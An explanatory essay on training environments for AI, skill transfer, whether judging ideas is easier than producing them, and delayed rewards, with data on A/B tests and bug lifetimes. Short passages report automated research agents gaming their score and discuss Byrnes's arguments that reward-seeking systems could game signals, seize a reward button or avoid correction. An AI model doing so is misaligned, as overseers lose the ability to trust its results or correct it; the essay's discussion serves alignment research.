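Interviewees said that high-quality tasks are hard to buy. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write the tasks. Another said that people often have an AI throw together a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Bad tasks also waste computing power. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task.

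The supply of tasks has to keep growing because a task becomes less useful as the model gets better at it. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The tasks also need to range in difficulty without large gaps, so that a model can start to solve the hardest ones after learning from easier ones.

In the interviews, one founder said that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer to other abilities as well as some other tasks do. This is one person's impression, but the founder has a commercial reason to notice. A researcher said that some solutions that pass a task's unit tests make better design trade-offs than others. Coding environments now often include tools that engineers use at work, such as issue trackers, which make the tasks more realistic but don't help the grader identify the better design.

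### Whether better environments would speed things up

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that better environments will help keep AI progress on its existing trend, rather than cause the sudden jump that some people in 2025 expected once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He agrees that better environments will matter a lot, but he thinks they already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The trend is the sum of many such advances, each of which feels big to the people working on it, and progress would slow down without them.

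Greenblatt also estimates how many environments labs could afford. A company that spends $20 billion a year and puts a twentieth of it, $1 billion, into environments could buy 10 million at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. At $0.10 to $1 per attempt and 100 to 1,000 attempts, training on one hard software task costs between $10 and $1,000, and he thinks it could be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the environment. Mechanize's $2,400 is above his range, which would justify spending even more on each task.

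Greenblatt expects AI systems to help people build mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He is responding to the objection that AI systems will soon build good environments themselves, and that progress will then take off. He guesses that human engineers take a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. To do this alone, an AI would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years.

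Two readers thought he was underrating this possibility. One asked why automated environment building didn't play a bigger part in his forecast, since it could let AI systems improve themselves. The other asked how sure he was that models were many years from building hard environments on their own, citing the code that lets a GPT model play Pokémon.

The readers have a good point about timing, because agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Greenblatt's threshold may be closer than he thought. Machines already generate coding tasks in bulk, as SWE-smith and the self-play systems show. But the quality of an environment is harder to check than the code that runs it. Somebody has to decide whether a high score means good work, which is itself an open-ended task. AI systems that build environments can therefore supply many more checkable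 tasks before they can supply good graders for design, and training on those tasks helps with design only if skill transfers.

It is also unclear whether AI's help has pushed progress above the trend. Google found no significant overall acceleration in October. On 29 November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements can be true if AI contributes a lot but the work people still do, or a shortage of computing power, limits overall progress. According to the think tank IFP, a letter signed in July by over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies implies that those companies are close to fully automating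 AI research. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress toward this but says people understand less about how much it will accelerate AI capabilities.

Greenblatt discussed another possible advance that matters more for transfer. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have found a much better way to verify answers and to have used it to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He accepted that this could help with qualities like clean, readable code, but guessed that it would add less than three months' progress on software agents, because methods for checking written proofs mostly wouldn't carry over to checking software.

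### Skills that people learn on the job

Some skills may be missing from every training environment because they are specific to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that her lab prepares slides in its own way, and nobody will build a separate training program for each small task in each lab. Human workers are valuable because they learn such things on the job.

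Patel also points to the labs' spending on environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, and that the labs must therefore expect them to keep generalising badly.

The labs' spending is good evidence that transfer isn't complete, but it doesn't show whether transfer is weak or merely slower than direct practice. A company may train a capable new employee in Excel because a week of lessons is cheaper than a month of mistakes. A lab has even more reason to train its model, since it does so once and every customer benefits. Patel accepts this argument for common tools like browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on knowledge specific to one company.

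His point about local knowledge is harder to answer. Fixing every public caching bug doesn't teach a model that this shop's suppliers send new prices at night, or that the owner would rather have a slow page than a wrong price. Staff or company documents could supply the facts that somebody has written down, but people discover others only when something goes wrong.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a similar argument in his conversation with Cotra. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. When Cotra asked what would happen if skills from games, code and simulations transferred well enough to avoid this, Narayanan said that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against his view. The Slay the Spire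 results don't meet that standard, because the sequel is another game with a clear winner.

Narayanan adds that the consequences of mistakes matter as much as the difficulty of collecting data. Someone can correct an agent's mistakes in a research summary, but an agent that shops online spends real money. By this reasoning, an AI can safely practise writing caches in a copy of the shop, but not on live customers.

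Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that AI gets good at what it can practise and at little else. He reports seeing no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning produces broad transfer. He points to Mechanize's account of its work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Reed also thinks that reading about a task is poor preparation for doing it. A model can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion and still play it badly. For most jobs, such as raising money for a startup, he thinks the training data contain only advice, with no equivalent of GitHub.

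Software is Reed's main exception because code is the work itself rather than a description of it, so transfer is more plausible for software than for fundraising. But the exception applies more to writing code than to choosing a design. Public repositories usually leave out the designs their developers rejected, so a model can read many finished designs and still get little practice at choosing between alternatives.

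Reed's most useful argument is that even if skill transfers, a lab that can't score a task can't easily tell whether its new model has improved at it. Suppose two training methods produce models that score equally well on checkable bugs, but one method's models design better caches. The lab has no reason to prefer that method unless experienced engineers compare the designs, or someone runs the shops long enough to see which caches cause trouble.

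## Whether an engineering idea can be judged before it is tried

Experienced engineers might be able to read two cache designs and reliably pick the better one. If so, a lab could use their choices as the reward for design work, or train a model to imitate those choices, without having to run any shops for months. The reward would cost little and be available the day the design was finished. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judgements.

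### Evaluating work and producing it

In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked how anyone could train an AI to do good safety research when researchers don't agree on what good research is. Leike, who then co-led a safety team at OpenAI, answered that evaluating this research is fundamentally easier than doing it, though still hard. He said it is much easier to read a paper and see that its idea is good than to come up with the idea.

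He also gave a software example. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second AI model points to one, a person can usually confirm it easily. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applies this to a model that writes an entire code base. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a more extreme example. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to build, but checking that it works properly is quick.

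In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) takes the opposite view. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. For example, his neck sometimes gets sore, and it takes him a while to work out that his chair and screen are badly placed. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He thinks the same happens when a client hires someone to write code. The client can't easily tell whether the code does what they want or has security holes, and stating what they want precisely enough for a program to check is at least as much work as writing the code.

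Several readers replied that Wentworth was answering a different question. Leike's principle is that evaluating is easier than producing, which can be true even if evaluating is hard. On this view, hidden faults in a fridge count against the principle only if building a better fridge is easier than noticing them. Another reader said he can tell whether a bottle is watertight but doesn't know how to make one.

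These replies seem right about the comparison, but a reward function also has to detect the faults that matter. Wentworth argues in the discussion that people can hand off whatever is easy to check, so achieving an important property that is hard to check becomes the main bottleneck. Maintainability is one such property in software.

Another reader said the answer varies within his own programming work. He can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could build it. But he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build unless he knows the plan for the whole project, and he learns whether it was useful only after people have used it for a few months. Both sides could therefore be right about different parts of the same change. A reviewer can check the cache's code fairly easily but will find it harder to decide whether the shop should have a cache.

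In Leike's bug example, a report of a bug is easier to check than a report that there are none. If a model reports that the cache serves old prices, an engineer can change a price, run a search and see whether the old one comes back. A report of no problems gives the engineer nothing to reproduce, but a reward for good designs depends on both kinds of report.

Leike's team had a way to measure part of this problem. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a piece of work. The researchers train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and separately ask a model to write a critique. Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model identifies 90% of the flawed versions but the critiques mention only 60% of the flaws. The gap suggests that the model can detect many problems its critiques leave out. Filan worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound good to people, and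 Leike agreed that this was a serious concern researchers would have to test. A small gap also wouldn't rule out flaws that neither model can detect.

The person using the critique still needs some expertise. In a preliminary experiment that Leike described, people who couldn't program tried to find problems in code with an AI's help but didn't know what to ask.

### Why P versus NP does not settle the dispute

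People often support the idea that evaluation is easier with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a filled-in grid quickly. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems that have this feature. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a fast program V such that, for every instance x,

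the answer is yes exactly when some short w gives V(x, w) = 1.

For Sudoku, x is the puzzle, w is a filled-in grid, and V checks the rows, columns and boxes. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, even though solutions to all of them can be checked quickly.

This definition takes V as given, so it compares finding an answer with checking one only for problems that already have a written test. The difficulty with open-ended engineering is that no such test exists. For the cache, x would be the shop, w would be a design, and V would have to return 1 exactly when the design was good for the shop. Anyone who had V could use it as the reward function.

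Wentworth said that finding the best fridge for his own long-term values was outside NP. One reader replied that he agreed but thought this was misleading, because it makes the choice sound like a problem that needs too much computing power. Nobody has stated it as a computational problem at all. If Wentworth could write a function that scored fridges, he could run it on every fridge in the shop and buy the one with the highest score.

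Checking a solution isn't always easier than producing one, even when the definition of success is exact. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. In practice, a grader can reject submissions it can't check, just as a code reviewer who can't follow a patch can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

A reward could use the same rule. For the shop, it could reject any cache unless every price change goes through one function that also clears the stored searches. A program can check this by looking for code that writes prices anywhere else. The rule would reject some good designs, but the grader would no longer have to work out whether a complicated design was safe. The rule wouldn't help the grader decide whether the cache was worth having.

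### Work that people judge by numbers, experiments or argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by the methods available for evaluating it. "Number go up" research has a clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Evaluating what he calls normal science takes more judgement, but experiments and mathematical proofs limit how far evaluators can go wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the future, evaluators can only think and argue, at least until after they have to decide.

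Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where experts keep disagreeing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast does count, even though it will eventually turn out true or false, because nobody can look up the answer at the time they have to judge it.

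A single software change can raise questions of all these kinds:

| Question about the cache | How to judge it on the first day |
|---|---|
| Does it make searches faster? | Measure response time on recorded traffic |
| Can it serve old prices? | Change prices in a copy of the shop, then search |
| Will it make the shop harder to change next year? | Mostly by argument |

Some questions can become easier to test over time. Carlsmith notes that parts of AI safety began as pure theory and became testable as AI systems improved. Patel and colleagues' follow-on tasks similarly made maintainability easier to test, though people still have to argue about which tasks are realistic.

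An engineer can also reject some ideas with a short calculation. Suppose every search takes equally long and retrieving a cached result takes no time. If the shop's logs show that 10% of searches repeat an earlier one before its cached result expires, no cache with that expiry time can reduce the average search time by more than 10%, however well it is written. The engineer can repair the slow database query instead. Engineers can judge some ideas before trying them because they know how the parts of a program fit together. Ideas are harder to judge in advance when their success depends on how people will behave.

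### How often good-looking changes work

The best evidence about forecasts comes from websites, where companies test changes with randomised trials called A/B tests. The company randomly shows each visitor either the old or the new version of the site, then compares a metric such as sales between the two groups. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, about a third made no significant difference, and about a third made it worse.

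Other companies have reported similar or lower success rates. Microsoft's Bing (2013) put its rate below a third and attributed this to the product already being well optimised. Slides by Kohavi (2022) give rates of 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* reports that about 70% of the effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform were truly zero.

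Somebody had thought each of these ideas was worth building, and at Microsoft the ideas had also passed internal evaluations. Those evaluations may still have been useful, because the rejected ideas might have done even worse, and nobody tested them. Kohavi and colleagues also mention that teams run more experiments when they are unsure, but doubt that this explains much of the low success rate, since Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded.

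Asking people to predict results is more informative than looking at success rates, which measure forecasting only indirectly. Microsoft's experimentation team surveyed people about eight past A/B tests, asking whether version A had won, version B had won, or there was no significant difference. The team offered a polo shirt to anyone who got at least six right. More than 200 people replied, and nobody got that many right. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would average about 2.7.

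In another contest, 21 people tried to pick the most successful of six designs for a house-search box, and three of them did. Random guessing would have produced three or four correct picks on average. The contest took place at the company that had created the designs, so the people guessing were familiar with this kind of work. The winning design raised referral revenue by almost 10%.

These results probably understate how well people can predict. The team made the survey to convince colleagues that they were bad at predicting, so it had a reason to choose tests with surprising results. One contest with six designs is also very little evidence. Still, nothing in the results suggests that professional judgement was much better than chance on questions like these.

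People also reject good ideas. At Amazon, the engineer Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president for marketing thought it would distract people from paying, and Amazon told Linden to stop working on it. He ran an A/B test anyway, which showed that the feature was very valuable. A grader trained on the vice-president's decisions would have penalised the feature.

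Most of these were predictions about what visitors would click or buy. Engineers should be better at predicting whether code will run faster, but *Merged, Not Measured* found that maintainers also merge AI-written optimizations that don't clearly make code faster.

Evidence on AI-generated research ideas bears more directly on whether a model could grade its own designs. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2025 studies in which experts reviewed ideas that language models had generated. The ideas often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

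### What an imperfect judge is worth

A judge can be right most of the time and still approve more bad ideas than good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in three is good and a judge is right 64% of the time on both good and bad ideas. Out of 300 ideas, 100 are good, and the judge approves 64 of them. It also approves 36% of the 200 bad ones, which is 72. Only 64 of the 136 approved ideas, or 47%, are good.

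In general, if p is the share of good ideas and a is the judge's accuracy, the share of approved ideas that are good is

ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)).

If one in three ideas is good, a judge would have to be right about 89% of the time for 80% of the ideas it approves to be good. If only 47% of the ideas one judge approves are good, adding a second, equally accurate judge and keeping only the ideas both approve would raise the share to 61%, but only if their mistakes were independent. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

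Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use the same reasoning to work out how often a winning A/B test is a false alarm. They assume that a test detects 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly declares 2.5% of the useless ones to be improvements. Comparing such a test with the imaginary judge gives these results:

| Share of ideas that are good | Good among those the judge approves | Good among those that win an A/B test |
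|---|---|---|
| One in three | 47% | 94% |
| 15% (as at Bing) | 24% | 85% |
| 8% (as at Airbnb's search) | 13% | 74% |

The experiment is better than the judge mainly because it passes so few bad ideas. It detects only somewhat more of the good ones, 80% compared with the judge's 64%.

An experiment loses this advantage if it is too small. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new web page and 3 of 82 responded to the old one, an apparent improvement of 337%. They calculate that a test this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Even if one idea in three worked, 63% of positive results from such tests would be false.

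The judge can still save money, though the 47% figure would be alarming if a company built everything the judge approved. The company would have to try three ideas on average to find a good one, or about 2.1 if it tried only approved ideas. But it would then never try 36% of the good ideas, which might include Linden's shopping-cart feature. A mediocre judge is therefore more useful when trials are expensive and losing a good idea doesn't matter much.

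Training can use an even weaker judge. If approval gives a reward of 1 and rejection 0, good ideas earn 0.64 on average and bad ones 0.36, so training still favours good ideas as long as the judge's mistakes are random. Consistent mistakes do more harm. If the judge approves every cache that comes with a confident design document, useless caches with such documents earn 1 each time, more than the average good idea.

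A judge's usefulness as a reward depends heavily on the kind of mistakes it makes, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. The 2025 finding about convincing but ineffective ideas is worrying because it suggests a consistent mistake.

### Running the idea and rewarding the result

If forecasts are unreliable, a lab can instead have a machine build and run each idea and use the result as the reward. Si and colleagues did this for research on training language models. Their system takes an idea in plain words, has a language model write the code changes, runs the experiment and returns a score. It scored ideas on two tasks: training a small language model faster, and improving the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO for training a model to solve maths problems.

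When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 implemented their own ideas on the first task, more than 90% ran successfully. The researchers then used the results to look for better ideas in two ways.

In the first experiment, a model proposed a batch of ideas, saw their scores, and then proposed variations on the best ideas and new ideas unlike earlier ones. Within ten rounds, this search reduced the small model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. It also raised accuracy on the maths task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford graduate course had reached on the same assignment. Human experts were far ahead on training time, with a record of under 2.1 minutes. The search also did clearly better than asking for the same number of ideas without showing the model any results.

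In the second experiment, Si and colleagues used the score as a reward for reinforcement learning. An open model with 30 billion parameters proposed 128 or 256 ideas at a time, and ideas that failed to run scored zero. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the maths task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the other task, but the best idea in each batch did not improve.

The model had learned to propose simple ideas that were likely to run. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch on the training-speed task were versions of the same two: swapping one standard component for another, and averaging the model's weights from different points in training. By the end, 119 were. The model also spent less time thinking before each proposal. The researchers suspect that longer thinking led to more complicated ideas, which failed to run more often.

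A rough calculation suggests that fewer failures could explain the whole rise in the average reward. On the training-speed task, the unmodified program would have earned about 0.307. If every idea that ran had matched that reward, increasing the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would have raised the average from 0.194 to 0.246. The real scores varied, so this doesn't prove that the ideas were no better. But even at the end of training, the average proposal earned a lower reward than the unmodified program would have.

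Reinforcement learning of this kind maximises the average score, while a researcher usually wants one excellent idea. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.31, and a bold one scores 0.40 one time in five and otherwise fails and scores 0. The bold idea averages only 0.08, so training moves the model towards the safe one. But a batch of 128 different bold ideas would almost certainly include one that scored 0.40.

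Whether the average or the best result matters more in software depends on the job. A company that merges hundreds of routine patches a week should care about their average quality, because it keeps all of them. When it chooses a design for its shop, it can compare many candidates and build only the best, so a reward that removes unusual candidates does real harm.

This problem may come more from the training method than from running the ideas, since the search using the same scores did find better ideas. Si and colleagues briefly tried three fixes, including a penalty for proposing similar ideas, and saw no clear early gains. They used one medium-sized model and only two prompts, so a stronger model, or one trained on more varied problems, might not narrow its ideas as much.

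### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested the same approach with agents that were free to plan their own work. In the experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe, nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

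(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97 of the gap.

The agents reached 0.97 on a task about predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They took five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and had reached 0.23. The people were adjusting known methods and the agents were free to invent new ones, so this doesn't compare equal efforts at the same job. It is still a very large difference for the money. (The agents also found ways to game the score, which the researchers had not predicted.)

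The experiment provides more evidence that forecasts are unreliable. The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers also had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance. Many of these sounded principled but didn't work, and the method did much worse than giving each agent a vague direction and letting it adjust.

Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, as Si and colleagues' model did, although these agents weren't being trained. Giving each agent a different starting direction largely prevented this and led to a better final score. Wen and colleagues suggest that research may need variety more than good taste, if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well. This is plausible when a trial takes a couple of hours, as training runs did here, but a software company can't try every design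 for a year.

The agents also did better without a fixed procedure. Without one, they ran small, quick experiments to test an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run. The shop could similarly count repeated searches in its logs before building the cache. Such checks are a practical compromise between relying on a judge and trying every idea.

Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, take his side in the dispute over evaluation. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise the solutions themselves. However, they already knew from the score which solutions worked. Understanding a known success is easier than picking it out from untested proposals, so their experience is weak evidence that people could have judged the ideas in advance.

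The results didn't always carry over to other settings. When the researchers tried two of the ideas on maths and coding data, the best one worked on both and the other worked only on maths. They also took an idea that had recovered 0.78 of the gap and tried it in Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set it up badly. They add that production work brings vaguer requirements, such as using the hardware efficiently and fitting the existing infrastructure. A software company has many requirements like these.

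Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers will need metrics that agents can improve on for a long time without merely fitting the quirks of one dataset. If they are right, the reward function matters more as experiments become easier to run. A hundred agents could each build a cache for the shop in a day, but somebody would still have to decide how to compare the caches.

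An old Microsoft experiment shows what that decision can involve. The company was considering whether to add more adverts to the home page of its MSN website. Adverts bring in money but may annoy visitors, so the team first had to agree on what a page view and a click were worth. It estimated a click's value in two ways, from the value that other Microsoft sites put on a visitor and from the cost of attracting one through search adverts, and the results were close enough to agree on a figure. In a 12-day trial on 5% of American visitors, clicks fell by 0.35%. The lost clicks were worth more than the adverts would earn, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

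A 12-day trial of the cache would measure only the faster searches, because the extra work for developers might take years to show.

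## Rewarding results afterwards, and how long bad ideas stay hidden

If twelve days is too short to judge the cache, the shop can wait longer. A lab could do the same for engineering in general by writing no objective, letting an AI system do the work, and rewarding it once people know the work turned out well. Nobody would then have to predict which designs will succeed or agree on the weights in a rubric. But the lab would have to wait to give the reward, so the proposal depends on how long bad engineering decisions take to show.

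### Rewards from the world

The best-known argument for this approach is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A system that learns from such scores can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. For example, the Amazon vice-president who disliked shopping-cart recommendations would have scored them badly no matter how much they increased sales.

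Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure effects in the world, such as profit, sales, error rates, exam results or energy use. People can still supply some of these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence about the recipe than the opinion of an expert who has only read it.

No single signal matches what a user wants, so they propose a neural network that combines them. It takes in the system's interactions with the user and the world, and produces one number. They leave the details open, but the simplest version would be

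reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a signal and the network picks the weights w to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback then adjusts the network. Learning happens at two levels: the system learns to raise the reward, and the reward changes to raise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can support a large amount of learning this way.

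In the web shop, the owner might ask for faster pages and happy customers, and the network might put weight on response time and complaints. If the owner is unhappy about complaints about outdated prices, the weight on complaints goes up. As with a reward model, nobody has to write the objective down. But the correction comes only after customers have seen outdated prices and the owner has heard about it.

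Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a system could game any of these signals. If the reward for improving someone's fitness counts steps on a wearable tracker, the system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Changing how the signals are weighted doesn't help if every mixture rewards some bad behaviour. Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, but they think people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error, as they do when they set goals for each other. Byrnes agrees that this works today but expects it to fail once systems can plan ways to avoid correction.

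Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, according to an announcement by one of its investors (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*).

Silver and Sutton also note that a new drug needs real-world trials, which take time even if AI helps design the drug. They count this delay as a possible safety benefit, a "natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself. The same kind of delay would slow down a system learning to design software from its results.

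### A button to press when sure

*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a simpler scheme. The reward function is a physical button, and a person promises to press it if the AI does a certain job. In Byrnes's example, the AI gets a bank account with $100,000, and the person promises to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account. The person waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, and uses that time to check for law-breaking or other "funny business", which the person alone defines.

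The person needs competent lawyers and accountants but no special skill at supervising AI, and the police or the public have a year to notice anything the checks missed. Byrnes has in mind future systems that plan towards goals somewhat as people do, rather than today's language models. He thinks the plan is terrible in the long run, because a capable enough system would take control of the button. He wrote about it because he expects people to try it.

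People might press the reward button too early, for example because a plan sounds good and flatters them. Byrnes says they should wait until they have seen the plan work and are sure they won't regret pressing it. They could also have an undo option that reverses whatever the AI learned from the press.

A different objection is that keeping people in the loop removes most of the value of automation. Noosphere89, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, supports it with Wentworth's experience at a mortgage startup. The company could automate about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan. But most loans had something odd about them, such as a half-finished roof repair or an ex-spouse on the title, so most still needed a person and the company couldn't offer instant decisions. If a loan has ten conditions and software has a 90% chance of handling each one, independently of the others, it can handle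 all ten for only about 35% of loans.

A critic put this objection to Byrnes, adding that human grading is slow and expensive and can't take an AI far beyond what an expert could check. Byrnes replied that the AI in his example does the entire job of making the billion dollars. The person only judges the result, which people can do without knowing how to produce it, just as anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry. The critic largely accepted this and said the bigger problem was keeping the AI away from the button.

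Byrnes seems right about the work involved. Someone who grades finished projects for training doesn't keep customers waiting, unlike someone who has to approve each loan. The grading also adds little work if it takes a few days at the end of a year-long project. But the critic is still right that the method is slow, since someone who has to be sure they won't regret pressing the button may have to wait a very long time.

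Byrnes says the method fails where wrong answers can persuade people, as in AI safety research. Experts in that field have disagreed for years about which plans would work, so some of them must find wrong arguments convincing. An AI rewarded when someone presses the button only needs a plan that convinces that person. Byrnes is interested in having two copies of the AI argue for and against a plan, but doesn't expect that to be enough.

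Software is easier in this respect because its owner eventually has to deal with its flaws, but a year may not be long enough for them to appear. In the cache example, the owner would press the button after twelve months of fast searches and first see the previous day's prices six months later. By then the AI might have had six more months of training, and removing the effect of one old reward would be much harder than restoring a copy of the AI saved the day before.

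### How long faults stay hidden

Security flaws provide some of the best measurements of delay, because public databases list them and version history shows when they entered the code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it, for 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. The method was checked on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced. The average was about four years overall, about two in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

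The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the mean is m years, the share of flaws that have come to light after t years is

1 − e^(−t/m).

This gives the following shares for different waits:

| Wait before the verdict | Mean of 2 years (Chromium) | Mean of 4 years (all projects) | Mean of 7 years (OpenSSL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 22% | 13% |
| 18 months | 53% | 31% | 19% |
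| 5 years | 92% | 71% | 51% |
| 10 years | 99% | 92% | 76% |

A first year without trouble is therefore weak evidence that code is secure. Suppose a fifth of all patches (an invented figure) contain a flaw that people will eventually find, after four years on average. If a patch causes no trouble for a year, the chance that it contains such a flaw falls only from 20% to about 16%. The evidence is probably a little weaker than this, because nobody can count the flaws that are still hidden.

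Security flaws may be an extreme case, since most cause no trouble until someone looks for them. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected about 125,000 bugs of all kinds from the history of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a tag naming the change that caused it, so a program can calculate how long the bug stayed hidden. The mean was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7. Within a year, 57% of the bugs came to light, but 13.5% stayed hidden for more than five years and 4.2% for more than ten.

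So a one-year wait would work fairly well for most ordinary bugs, though how well depends on the kind of bug. Race conditions, which appear only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order, took 5.1 years on average to find. Bugs in graphics code took 1.4 years, and Qu thinks they were found sooner because automatic tools test that code heavily.

Qu also reports that discovery is getting faster. Of the bugs introduced in 2022, developers found 69% within a year, compared with 31% for 2014 and none for 2010. The 2010 figure is hard to believe. Developers probably didn't use the tags much at the time, so the data would miss 2010 bugs that they fixed quickly. The figures for recent years also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. Some improvement seems likely, but these figures probably overstate it.

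One bug lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. The kernel keeps count of how many parts of the program are using an object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. While fixing a bug that froze the system, a developer removed a line that lowered one of these counts, so in some situations the count never reached zero and the memory was never freed. A reward for the 2006 change would have been positive for 19 years, since the change did fix the freeze.

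The fault was there from the first day, however, and running one particular test in a loop for about twenty minutes exposes it. Much of the delay in these statistics may likewise be the time people took to try the right thing, and AI agents that look for bugs all day could shorten it a lot. Other faults don't exist yet when the developer makes the decision. The cache served old prices for an hour only because two later developers raised its expiry time and added a supplier import, so testing on the first day could not have caught the problem.

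Bad design decisions are harder to date than bugs, because no single change fixes them. The best-documented regret in programming is probably the null reference, a value that means "this points to nothing". Tony Hoare added it to a programming language he was designing in 1965. He had wanted the compiler to guarantee that every reference was safe to use, but he included null because it was so easy to implement. Many later languages have it too, and programs often crash when they try to use a null reference as if it pointed to something. In 2009 Hoare called it his "billion-dollar mistake". Bugs of this type are still common. Qu counted 4,931 of them in the kernel, with an average delay of 2.2 years.

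If Hoare had held Byrnes's button, he might well have pressed it in 1966, or in 1975. His regret shows that a single bug can come to light within months while the decision that makes such bugs possible goes unquestioned for decades. One famous case can't show how often this happens, because people rarely give talks about design decisions that aged normally.

There is little direct evidence about how AI-written code ages, because the experiments by Patel and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues cover only one or two later changes.

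### What waiting costs

Reinforcement learning improves a policy in rounds of attempts, scores and updates. If each round has to wait for the previous round's scores, the delay limits how many rounds can happen.

| Time until the verdict | Rounds in a row per year | Rounds in a row per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (a test suite) | 52,560 | 525,600 |
| One day | 365 | 3,650 |
| Eighteen months (the cache) | 0.7 | 6.7 |
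| Four years (an average security flaw) | 0.25 | 2.5 |

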